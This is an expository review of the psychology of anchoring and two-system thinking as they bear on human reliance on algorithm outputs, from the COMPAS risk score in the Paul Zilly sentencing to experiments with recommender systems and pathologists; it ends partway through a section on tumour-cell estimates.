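# Anchoring and two-system thinking in reliance on algorithms and in the failure to notice their bias

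## What anchoring, two-system thinking and algorithmic bias mean

Judges, doctors, recruiters and people who use chatbots often make a decision with a computer's answer already in front of them. Psychologists find that people tend to move their judgement towards the answer, often accept it when it is wrong, and can fail to notice when it treats one group of people differently from another. Most of the proposed explanations predate the software. One is anchoring, the tendency of a person's judgement to move towards the first number or answer they see. Another is two-system thinking, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. The term "algorithm output" covers whatever the computer supplies, from a risk score to a chatbot's reply, as long as a person still makes the decision.

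### A judge and a risk score

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, describes how a court in Barron County, Wisconsin, sentenced Paul Zilly on 15 February 2013 for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether a defendant will offend again. The scores put Zilly at high risk of future violent crime and medium risk of reoffending in general. Babler said in court that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

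That November, after an appeal, Babler cut the prison term to 18 months and said that without COMPAS he would probably have given a year and six months in the first place. Such a direct estimate of a score's effect on a decision is unusual. Taken at face value, it means that the score added six months and that something else raised the sentence from the prosecutor's one year to 18 months. But Babler was recalling his decision nine months later, while correcting his own sentence, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score. An experiment can make the equivalent comparison by showing different numbers to different people.

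### Anchoring

An anchor is a number or answer that a person encounters before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement towards it. Zilly's scores may have acted as anchors. The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment with a wheel of fortune, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974.

The experimenters spun the wheel, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of the participants. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, explains that the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, which the original article does not mention. The median estimate was 25 percent among people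 who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the anchors. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The wheel matters because the participants had every reason to think its number was random. A random number contains no information about the United Nations, so any effect it has on an estimate is a mistake. With most anchors, the mistake is less clear. Collins gives the example of asking whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. A listener might reasonably suppose that the questioner picked 75 for a reason.

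Nor does an anchor have to come from someone else. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the group whose sequence began with 8 and 512 for the group whose sequence began with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards from the result, nowhere near far enough. (Psychologists have since proposed other accounts of why anchors work.)

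Unlike the wheel, a risk score is designed to be informative, and using an informative anchor can be sensible. In another of Collins's examples, someone making an offer on a four-bedroom house does well to start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra room. Anchoring is a bias only when the anchor pulls a judgment further than its information warrants.

It is hard to say how much Zilly's scores should have influenced his sentence. Tim Brennan, the Northpointe co-founder who created the score, testified at the appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. When ProPublica published its findings, Wisconsin had still not completed a statistical study of whether the tool worked there. In Broward County, Florida, ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with their later criminal charges and found that only 20 percent of those predicted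 to commit a violent crime went on to do so. A judge who knew all this would have had grounds to give the violence score limited weight, but we can't tell from this case whether six months in prison counts as limited weight.

### System 1 and System 2

Many explanations of why people accept an algorithm's output rest on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic and needs little working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they work on it. System 2 is slow and effortful and depends on that store. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed the two labels. In 2003, Evans's *In two minds* described System 1 as rapid, parallel processes that deliver only their final product to consciousness, and System 2 as sequential thinking that allows people to reason about hypothetical situations. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast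 and Slow* (2011) brought the labels to a general readership. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from its first chapter, illustrates them with arithmetic. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind whether or not people want it. Working out 17 × 24 takes a series of deliberate steps, with intermediate results to keep track of, and people should not attempt it while turning left into dense traffic. According to Kahneman, System 1 produces impressions all the time, and people adopt most of them with little or no revision.

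Reading the word "high" on a risk report takes no more effort than adding 2 + 2, but asking what the score leaves out takes more. Zilly said his score left out his conversion to Christianity and his struggle to give up drugs.

Kahneman calls the two systems useful fictions. He uses a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary and takes effort, not as an explanation. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, dropped the labels in favour of "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because "system" suggests that exactly two brain mechanisms produce the two kinds of thinking. They treat dependence on working memory as a defining difference between the types and speed as only a common one, so a quick answer does not prove that Type 1 processing produced it. Other psychologists dispute that thinking divides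 into two kinds at all.

### Two meanings of bias

Tversky and Kahneman use "bias" to mean a systematic error in a person's judgement that tends in a predictable direction. People who audit software use it to mean a systematic difference in how a program treats groups of people. Either can occur without the other. A judge can rely much too heavily on a score that errs equally for everybody, and a badly skewed score can go unread and affect no one. The worry is that a person will rely on a skewed output and so carry its skew into the decision.

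Both meanings exclude random mistakes. Bias in an algorithm is easy to overlook because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose two programs each assess 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in each group will reoffend. A false alarm is a high-risk label on someone who does not reoffend, and a miss is a low-risk label on someone who does.

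| Program | False alarms in A | Misses in A | False alarms in B | Misses in B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 160 of 200 |
| Skewed | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 160 of 200 |

Each program is right 80 percent of the time, both overall and within each group, and makes 20 false alarms and 20 misses in total. The even program splits both kinds of mistake equally between the groups. Under the skewed program, a person who will not reoffend has a 36 percent chance (18 out of 50) of a high-risk label in group A, but a 4 percent chance in group B. Only the skewed program has an algorithmic bias, meaning a systematic difference in errors or recommendations between groups.

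Someone who knows only that a program is 80 percent accurate cannot tell which of these two they have. Looking at cases one at a time will not help much either, since a false alarm in group A looks the same whichever program produced it. They would have to tally the errors by group. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar observation about people's own errors. To discover that only half of the predictions they felt 90 percent sure of came true, a person would have to sort past predictions by how sure they had been, which is not a natural thing to do.

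COMPAS came fairly close to the skewed program. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants in Broward County over two years, treating every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. By those counts, the program was correct for 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants, but its mistakes differed much more by race. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had a higher-risk label, against 23 percent of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, the program had rated 28 percent of Black defendants low risk, against 48 percent of white defendants.

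Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis, and it is hard to decide which comparison to make. In ProPublica's counts, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same thing in both groups. But the overall reoffending rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. When these rates differ, an imperfect program mathematically cannot give its high-risk label the same meaning in both groups and also make both kinds of mistake at equal rates. The Washington Post (2016) traced the dispute to an ethical question about what makes an algorithm fair. "Algorithmic bias" here means only that the errors differed systematically by group, which is true however that question is answered.

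### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting an algorithm's output when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by counting how often people agree with the algorithm on trials where it errs.

People also make the opposite mistake, called under-reliance, and reject an output that is right. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on AI advisers in *Advice from artificial intelligence* and found that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. Collins reanalysed data from an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts. Among those who chose the model, participants whose adjustments had to stay within a fixed limit were about as accurate as the model alone, while those who could change ten of the forecasts made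 them worse.

A person can easily reduce over-reliance by distrusting every output, but this increases under-reliance and can lead to more errors overall, as the programs in the table show. A person who accepts every output accepts all 40 wrong ones, the highest possible score for over-reliance, but still gets 160 cases right. If the same person would have got 140 right unaided, accepting everything was the better policy. A high count of over-reliance therefore does not by itself prove that anyone reasoned badly.

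Automation bias is an older name, from research on cockpits and control rooms, for errors that people make by deferring to an automated aid. The "bias" here is human bias. The term has since entered law. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, uses it for the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk AI system, and requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to remain aware of this tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of over-reliance on wrong outputs and links it to automation bias, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The legal wording covers more than experiments usually count. An overseer who approves a hundred correct outputs without reading them is relying automatically, but a researcher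 who counts accepted errors would find none.

These definitions leave three questions. Why does the first output a person sees pull their judgement towards it, and is that pull stronger than the output justifies? Why do people so often miss the output's errors and its differences between groups? Who is less affected? Much of the interest in the third question has centred on need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty set out to measure it in 1982.

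## How a first number shifts a later estimate

Psychologists are much more certain that anchoring happens than why it happens. Their main explanations differ on what a person does between seeing a number and giving an estimate. They therefore also differ on whether anchoring should weaken when people have more time, are paid for accuracy, are warned, or have a reason to think the number is worthless. Most of the experiments use general-knowledge questions and don't involve an algorithm.

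### Stopping at the first plausible value

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later spelled out the steps, which Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they add or subtract something and test again until they reach a plausible value, which becomes their estimate.

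Epley and Gilovich studied anchors that people generate themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, knowing that the answer must be lower. If they find anything between −15°C and −40°C plausible, they adjust down from zero and stop at about −15°C, the near edge of that range, although the middle would be a better guess.

On this theory, whatever keeps people adjusting should weaken anchoring, and whatever interrupts them should strengthen it. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reviews the early tests. When people generated their own anchors, paying them for accuracy increased adjustment, while time pressure and alcohol reduced it. But payment, warnings and time pressure usually made no difference when the experimenter provided the anchor. Epley and Gilovich concluded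 that provided anchors must work through a different process. That process matters more here because an algorithm's output is a provided anchor.

### Finding facts that fit the number

The leading explanation was selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997. Suppose an experimenter asks whether the Volga is longer or shorter than 7,000 kilometres. People consider whether the river might be about that long and search their memory for facts that fit, such as the vastness of Russia. Those facts stay easy to recall, so when the experimenter then asks for the actual length, people base their estimate on them. If the first question had mentioned 1,800 kilometres, they might instead have remembered that the Volga lies entirely in the European part of the country.

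This account involves no adjustment, which would explain why effort doesn't help. Thinking harder about a slanted set of facts still produces a slanted answer. The account would also explain why Mussweiler found that a comparison still influenced people's estimates a week later.

The direct tests have not supported the selective accessibility theory, which holds that comparing something with an anchor brings anchor-like facts to mind. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues ran four experiments with what they call a signature test of the theory and a fifth with a different method. None produced evidence for it. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Štěpán Bahník had people compare something with an anchor and then name an example from the same category. If the theory were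 right, the examples should have resembled the anchor, but they did not.

Some evidence does support the theory. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that a comparison should add nothing if it only brings up facts that the estimate would have brought up anyway, and their results supported this. Harris and colleagues also think that some of the established tests rest on shaky theory, and they advise against using them. That weakens both the earlier positive results and their own negative ones. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. I would say only that nobody has recently managed to observe the proposed memory search directly.

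### A distorted scale or a helpful hint

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use numbers, not what they believe about the thing they are estimating. After someone has thought about 5 pounds, 100 pounds seems like a lot, so they choose a smaller number for the weight of a large dog, even though they picture the same dog as before. Psychologists call this scale distortion. In support of the theory, Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring when the anchor and the answer were in different units. Mussweiler's week-long effect is harder for the theory to explain, because the distortion should wear off within a week, although his participants met no other anchors in the meantime.

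Another possibility is that people take the number as a hint, as they might with the question about Elvis Presley's age. They infer that the true value is probably close to it and combine this with what else they know. The less they know, the more weight they should give the hint, and people do anchor more strongly on quantities they are unsure about. On this account, people make no error, at least until an experimenter deliberately chooses a misleading number. The account cannot explain why a number from the wheel of fortune affects estimates, unless participants doubted that the wheel was random.

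### Stopping early because thinking is costly

Lieder and colleagues kept the idea of adjustment but gave a different reason why people stop adjusting. Each step takes time that people could use for something else, so they asked how many steps a person should take.

In their model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value seems more probable in the light of what they know, they adopt it. If it seems less probable, they may adopt it anyway, and they do so more often when the difference in probability is small. After enough steps the anchor has no influence left. On average, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the early steps achieve the most, while every step takes the same time. A simplified version of the total cost after *t* steps is

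*total cost = c × D × rᵗ + g × t*

where *D* is the distance from the anchor to the value that the person's knowledge supports, *r* is the fraction of that distance left after each step, *c* is the cost of one unit of error and *g* is the cost of one step.

When estimating the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest, Americans often start from the familiar 100°C (212°F) and adjust downwards for the thin air. In a hypothetical case, unlimited thought would bring someone to 68°C, and each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance. The person loses 1 point for each degree of error and 3 points for each step.

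| Steps | Estimate | Error cost | Time cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100°C | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 84°C | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 76°C | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 72°C | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 70°C | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 69°C | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The best policy is to stop after three steps, at 72°C, because a fourth step would remove 2 points of error but add 3 points of time. The estimate is still 4 degrees too close to the anchor, even though the person was right to stop. A fourth step would be worthwhile if errors counted twice as much, but if time counted twice as much, the person should stop after two steps, at 76°C.

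Nobody can consult such a table without already knowing the answer, so in the model people settle in advance on a number of steps that is worthwhile on average over many questions. Lieder and colleagues call this "resource-rational", meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity. The model gives a reason to stop early, but it does not by itself show that people were right to start from the anchor. For that, Lieder and colleagues rely on the suggestive point that the numbers other people mention in everyday life tend to be relevant.

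### Time, money and warnings

The same team tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Participants saw ten past departure times of a bus, were told when a passenger had reached the stop, and predicted when he would depart. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second of thinking, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. In the first experiment they had to find their own starting point. In the second, they first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. The researchers estimated how far participants moved from their starting point towards the correct answer.

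| Costs in the round | No anchor provided (24 people) | Anchor provided (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted further from the anchor when errors were costly and less when time was costly, whether the experimenters had provided the anchor or people had generated it themselves. This contradicts Epley and Gilovich's view that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves.

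The percentages should be read with caution because bus delays are partly random. Even a perfect forecaster would guess too high for the short delays and too low for the long ones, and the calculation would count this as insufficient adjustment. The differences between rounds are better evidence, but they could also arise because people who lose nothing by being wrong have little reason to think about the question. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they used only two levels of each cost, so they can't tell whether people gradually take more steps as errors become more expensive or switch from a fast way of thinking to a slow one, as two-system theories propose.

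Röseler and colleagues find it hard to say whether the bus task measures anchoring, because it differs so much from the usual procedure. They ran four preregistered experiments with 898 participants, publishing their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers after seeing numbers that were about double or half the true lengths. One group had two minutes for the whole list and the other had no time limit. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, which is a very large effect, but it was similar with time pressure (1,629 kilometres) and without it (1,507 kilometres). In another experiment, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run. A time limit cut the average response time from about 10 seconds to about 4, but again did not increase the effect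 of the anchors.

In the remaining two experiments, Röseler and colleagues changed how people answered, and the usual anchoring effect did not appear. When 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line that also displayed the anchor, raising the anchor by 100 kilometres lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometres. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of the letter "b" in a grid, a hint had no clear effect on their choices. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

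A defender of insufficient adjustment could reply that hurried people adjust faster instead of stopping sooner, or that the whole process takes less than a second. Röseler and colleagues concede that the first may have happened in the river experiment. They do not believe that adjustment takes only a tiny fraction of a second, because people can describe their adjustments step by step. They keep the idea of adjustment but suggest that people move back and forth rather than steadily away from the anchor.

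Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that financial incentives increased adjustment from both provided and self-generated anchors, but only when people knew which way to adjust. This may be why money helps only sometimes, since someone who doesn't know whether the answer lies above or below the anchor can think for a long time and end up back at it.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports the largest single experiment on these questions, with 1,968 participants and provided anchors. Paying people for accuracy and telling them which side of the anchor the answer was on each had little or no effect. The second result is hard to reconcile with Simmons and his colleagues' explanation. Giving people a second mental task to do at the same time strengthened anchoring, as the adjustment theories predict, although Röseler and colleagues cite failed attempts to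 replicate a similar finding by Epley and Gilovich. Debiasing measures, which are designed to counteract the anchor, weakened the effect, so the earlier conclusion that nothing helps against a provided anchor was too pessimistic.

### How large the effect is, and where it fades

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combine 2,601 results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means about 80 percent of people who see a high anchor give an estimate above the average of those who see a low one. The effect remained large after the researchers allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Richard Klein and many collaborators repeated classic anchoring questions in 36 samples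 and found larger effects than the original studies did.

Anchoring also affects experienced professionals. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a 2001 study by Birte Englich and Mussweiler in which the prosecutor's demand influenced the sentences given by trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience. In Paul Zilly's case, the judge had both a prosecutor's recommendation and a risk score.

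The effect varies a great deal around this average, however. Schley and Weingarten find that it is smaller, or absent, when the number is random, when it measures something other than what people have to estimate, or when people merely come across it. Replication Index, a website about the credibility of psychological research, describes a well-known experiment of the last kind. People rated a footballer as more likely to make a successful tackle when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. Later research has not supported this kind of incidental anchoring.

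Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that an arbitrary number, taken from people's social security numbers, strongly influenced how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried to repeat this and found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries, as quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. It found a moderate effect, which was smaller than the early reports had suggested and larger when the anchor was not random.

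This pattern gives the hint account more support than it usually gets. If people respond to an anchor partly because they think it is informative, random numbers should influence them less than meaningful ones, and they do. The metastudy also found weaker effects for anchors that reveal less about the answer. The weak effect of numbers that measure something else fits scale distortion, but it fits the hint account equally well, because a weight in pounds is a poor clue to a height in feet. The wheel of fortune is therefore a poor guide to the usual strength of anchoring, though it is the clearest demonstration that anchoring can be an error. Anchoring tends to be stronger when the number bears on the question and when people look at it deliberately, and both are true of an algorithm's output.

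### A prediction game with true hints

Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher studied more realistic anchors like these in May and June 2018, on a phone app called Play the Future. Players score points for accurately predicting things like the weather, share prices and flight times. Yasseri and Reher added 62 questions, which 549 players answered without knowing they were in an experiment. Every player saw one hint and could spend a "key" to unlock a second. The second hint was a randomly assigned low or high figure, usually a true one from past results.

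The researchers measured the hints' effect by dividing the difference between the two groups' median predictions by the difference between their hints. A result of 0 means that the hints had no effect, and 1 means that the median predictions differed as much as the hints. The average was 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. As the gap between the hints grew, the gap between the predictions also grew, but by less and less, and players who received the same hint disagreed more among themselves. Frequent players were about as susceptible as occasional ones, and players with a good record in earlier games were not clearly less susceptible.

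Yasseri and Reher go further than their data allow when they describe the result as irrational reliance on the information people receive first. The hints were mostly accurate and relevant, so players had good reason to use them, and nobody calculated how much weight a sensible forecaster would have given them. In eight of the questions, the first hint was irrelevant, and players did not follow it blindly.

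In another 12 questions, which are more relevant to advice, the second hint was an invented prediction that the app attributed to a member of the Play the Future team. These hints consistently moved players further than the factual ones did. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were different, but it suggests that people give a number extra weight when it is presented as an answer to their question, as an algorithm's output is.

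### When the anchor is informative and comes with reasons

An algorithm's output is meant to be informative and often comes with an explanation. The theories disagree about how this should affect a person's judgement.

If people adjust an algorithm's output only until they reach a value that seems plausible, they would not adjust an output that already seems plausible, but they would start to adjust an absurd one. Most of the errors they accept would then be believable ones, and an explanation would matter only if it made a doubtful output believable.

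Under selective accessibility, the explanation given with an output matters more, because it supplies facts that fit the output and the person no longer has to search for them. A wrong answer with persuasive reasons should therefore shift the person's estimate more than the same answer alone. Reasons the person would have thought of anyway should add little, if Bahník and Strack are right about overlap. The natural remedy would be to look for facts that count against the output.

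If the scale-distortion account is right, an anchor's effect should depend on its units, not on reasons. A recommended sentence in months could pull a judge's sentence towards it, but a label such as "high risk" should not. The account therefore probably doesn't explain the six months that Judge Babler attributed to COMPAS.

If people treat the output as a hint, they should give it as much weight as they think its source deserves. That weight would depend on how good the reasons for the output are, and would fall to zero if people learned that the program had been guessing. Moving towards the output would often improve an estimate made this way.

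The resource-rational model implies that some over-reliance results from a policy that works well on average. Suppose a program gives 72°C for the boiling point of water on Everest. With the values in the example above, the first step of adjustment would remove 2 points of error but add 3 points of time, so the best policy is to accept the answer. Someone who has learned to expect outputs this close will also accept the rare one that is 32 degrees off, because they decide how much to think before they know how accurate the output is. This over-reliance should shrink when errors have worse consequences. If it does not, the model is wrong about why people accept the output.

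The adjustment theories all assume that a person who agrees with an algorithm started from its answer and failed to move away. Collins points out that the person may instead be deferring to the algorithm unless they see a clear reason not to. Researchers can see how far someone moved when the estimate is numerical, but only whether the person agreed when the recommendation is yes-or-no. Of the experiments here, the letter-counting task comes closest to a yes-or-no recommendation. It showed no anchoring, although with 60 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect.

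## What happens when the first number comes from an algorithm

When a judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves towards an algorithm's output. Experiments on topics from pop songs to tumours have found that judgements commonly move between a third and a little over half of the way. It is less clear how much of that movement the output caused, or whether it matters if people see the output before or after forming their own view.

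### Two measures of the pull

If people give an estimate before they see the output and another one afterwards, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Suppose someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50. They have moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0 and switching to 60 would give 1. Someone who reacts against the advice and drops to 35 scores −0.25.

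The formula works badly when the first estimate is already close to the advice. If the advice is 60, a person who starts at 58 and finishes at 61 instead of 60 has a weight of advice of 1.5 instead of 1. For a person who starts at 60, the weight is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. Researchers therefore often leave out cases with small gaps, count negative values as 0 and count values above 1 as 1. Counting negative values as 0 can make advice seem to have an influence when it has none. Suppose everyone ignores the advice, but half of them happen to move a fifth of the way towards it and half move equally far away from it. The true average is 0, but counting the negative values as 0 raises it to 0.1.

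An alternative is to fit two weights to all the answers at once, one for the first estimate and one for the advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people revised their forecasts after seeing advice. The fitted weight on advice was 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, but the average weight of advice was 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. One likely reason is that the fitting method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. A difference of 0.1 between two experiments may therefore come from different ways of calculating the weight.

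If people see the output before they have given any estimate, there is no first estimate to put into the formula. Researchers can instead use the measure that gave 0.36 for the wheel of fortune and 0.61 for Yasseri and Reher's prediction game. This measure, the anchoring index, compares a group that saw a high output with a group that saw a low one:

*anchoring index = (high group's estimate − low group's estimate) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)*

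The result depends partly on which anchors the experimenter picks. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed asking a separate group the same questions without an anchor and using the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers as the anchors. Both are then numbers that people might have come up with themselves, and results from very different questions can be averaged together.

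An average of 0.5 on either measure can mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the people copied the output and the rest ignored it. Neither measure shows why people moved or whether they were right to. Moving from 40 to 50 improves the estimate if the true answer is 55 but worsens it if the true answer is 30. The weight of advice is also ambiguous because a person's own first estimate is an anchor too. A high value can mean that the advice strongly influenced the person or that they were not very attached to their first answer.

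### Television ratings and risk scores

An early series of experiments concerned recommender systems, which predict how much a customer will like a product. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, had people rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the rating the system had shown them, in proportion to how far the researchers had altered it. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, an overview of later studies, reports that recommendations also change how much people are willing to pay.

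The viewers had just seen the programme, so they hardly needed a prediction of whether they would like it. But people may not have an exact rating in mind until asked for one, so a number could still influence them. The size of the influence also depended on how reliable the system seemed. This is hard to explain with the scale-distortion theory, because four stars should affect a person's sense of the scale equally whoever awarded them. It fits the idea that people treat the number as a hint.

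Companies that run such systems may judge them by how closely their predictions match customers' ratings. If the predictions influence the ratings, the systems will look more accurate than they are.

Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo ran two experiments with COMPAS, the program that scored Paul Zilly. In the first, 225 people recruited online read descriptions of 40 real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. A third saw only the descriptions, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw both, with a warning that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended similar wording for the courts.

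The three groups were right 54.2, 51.0 and 53.5 percent of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time, so people could have improved by copying it. The scores may still have influenced them, because a score can change many answers with little effect on accuracy if it spoils about as many as it corrects. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether the warning made anyone more careful about the scores of Black defendants.

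In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo tested influence directly by lowering each defendant's score by three points for one group and raising it by three for the other, within the limits of 0 and 10. People who saw the low scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and people who saw the high scores rated the same defendants at 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo report an average anchoring index of 0.57. The two averages suggest a weaker effect, since their difference of 2.08 is about a third of the six-point gap between the low and high scores, although that gap was narrower for defendants near either end of the scale. By either measure, a three-point error in the software's scores would have changed the ratings noticeably.

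Unlike Judge Babler, the participants could not send anyone to prison, and they had little information to challenge a score with. The second experiment also had no group without scores, so it shows how much the answers depended on the score but not how people would have judged the defendants without one.

### Changing the label on a number

How far people move their estimates toward a number depends partly on what they believe about its source. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the number itself. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that 163 was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from their guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those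 guesses.

Logg and her colleagues repeated the comparison with forecasts of where songs would rank on the American charts and predictions of how attractive, funny and enjoyable one person would find another.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
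| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The advice was the same in each row, so neither its size nor its accuracy can explain the differences. Theories in which a number has the same effect whatever its source cannot explain them either. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the results for romantic attraction, and the researchers expected people to give an algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people. At the time, researchers often assumed that the public distrusted algorithms. Baines and colleagues suggest that the way an experimenter introduces the adviser may explain why some studies find trust and others distrust.

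The participants moved less toward the advice than they should have. The usual benchmark is to give advice a weight of 0.5, because averaging two equally good, independent guesses is generally more accurate than relying on either one. The average of hundreds of guesses deserves much more weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and her colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random. By the researchers' reckoning, participants should have adopted the algorithm's number outright, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34, against 0.24 for the single person's. A large anchoring effect can therefore still leave people relying too little on the algorithm's output.

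Logg and her colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 professionals in American national security and to members of the public. The professionals put little weight on any advice, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) has more detailed evidence that beliefs about the source matter. Participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. The estimated weight a participant gave the AI was about 0.03 higher for every additional 10 percentage points of belief in its accuracy, and about 0.03 lower for every additional 10 points of confidence in their own first judgement. These are correlations, so people may also have decided that the AI was accurate because they found themselves following it. But the pattern is roughly what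 we would expect if they treated its recommendations as hints.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 specialists on a task from their own profession. Nearly all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests. If fewer than about 25 percent of the cells are tumour cells, one common type of DNA sequencing can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

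The specialists first assessed the images alone. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate and the cells it had detected shown on the screen. The AI was a working system, and its errors were real, not staged. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted weights to the specialists' own first estimates and to the AI's estimates.

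| Estimates included | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
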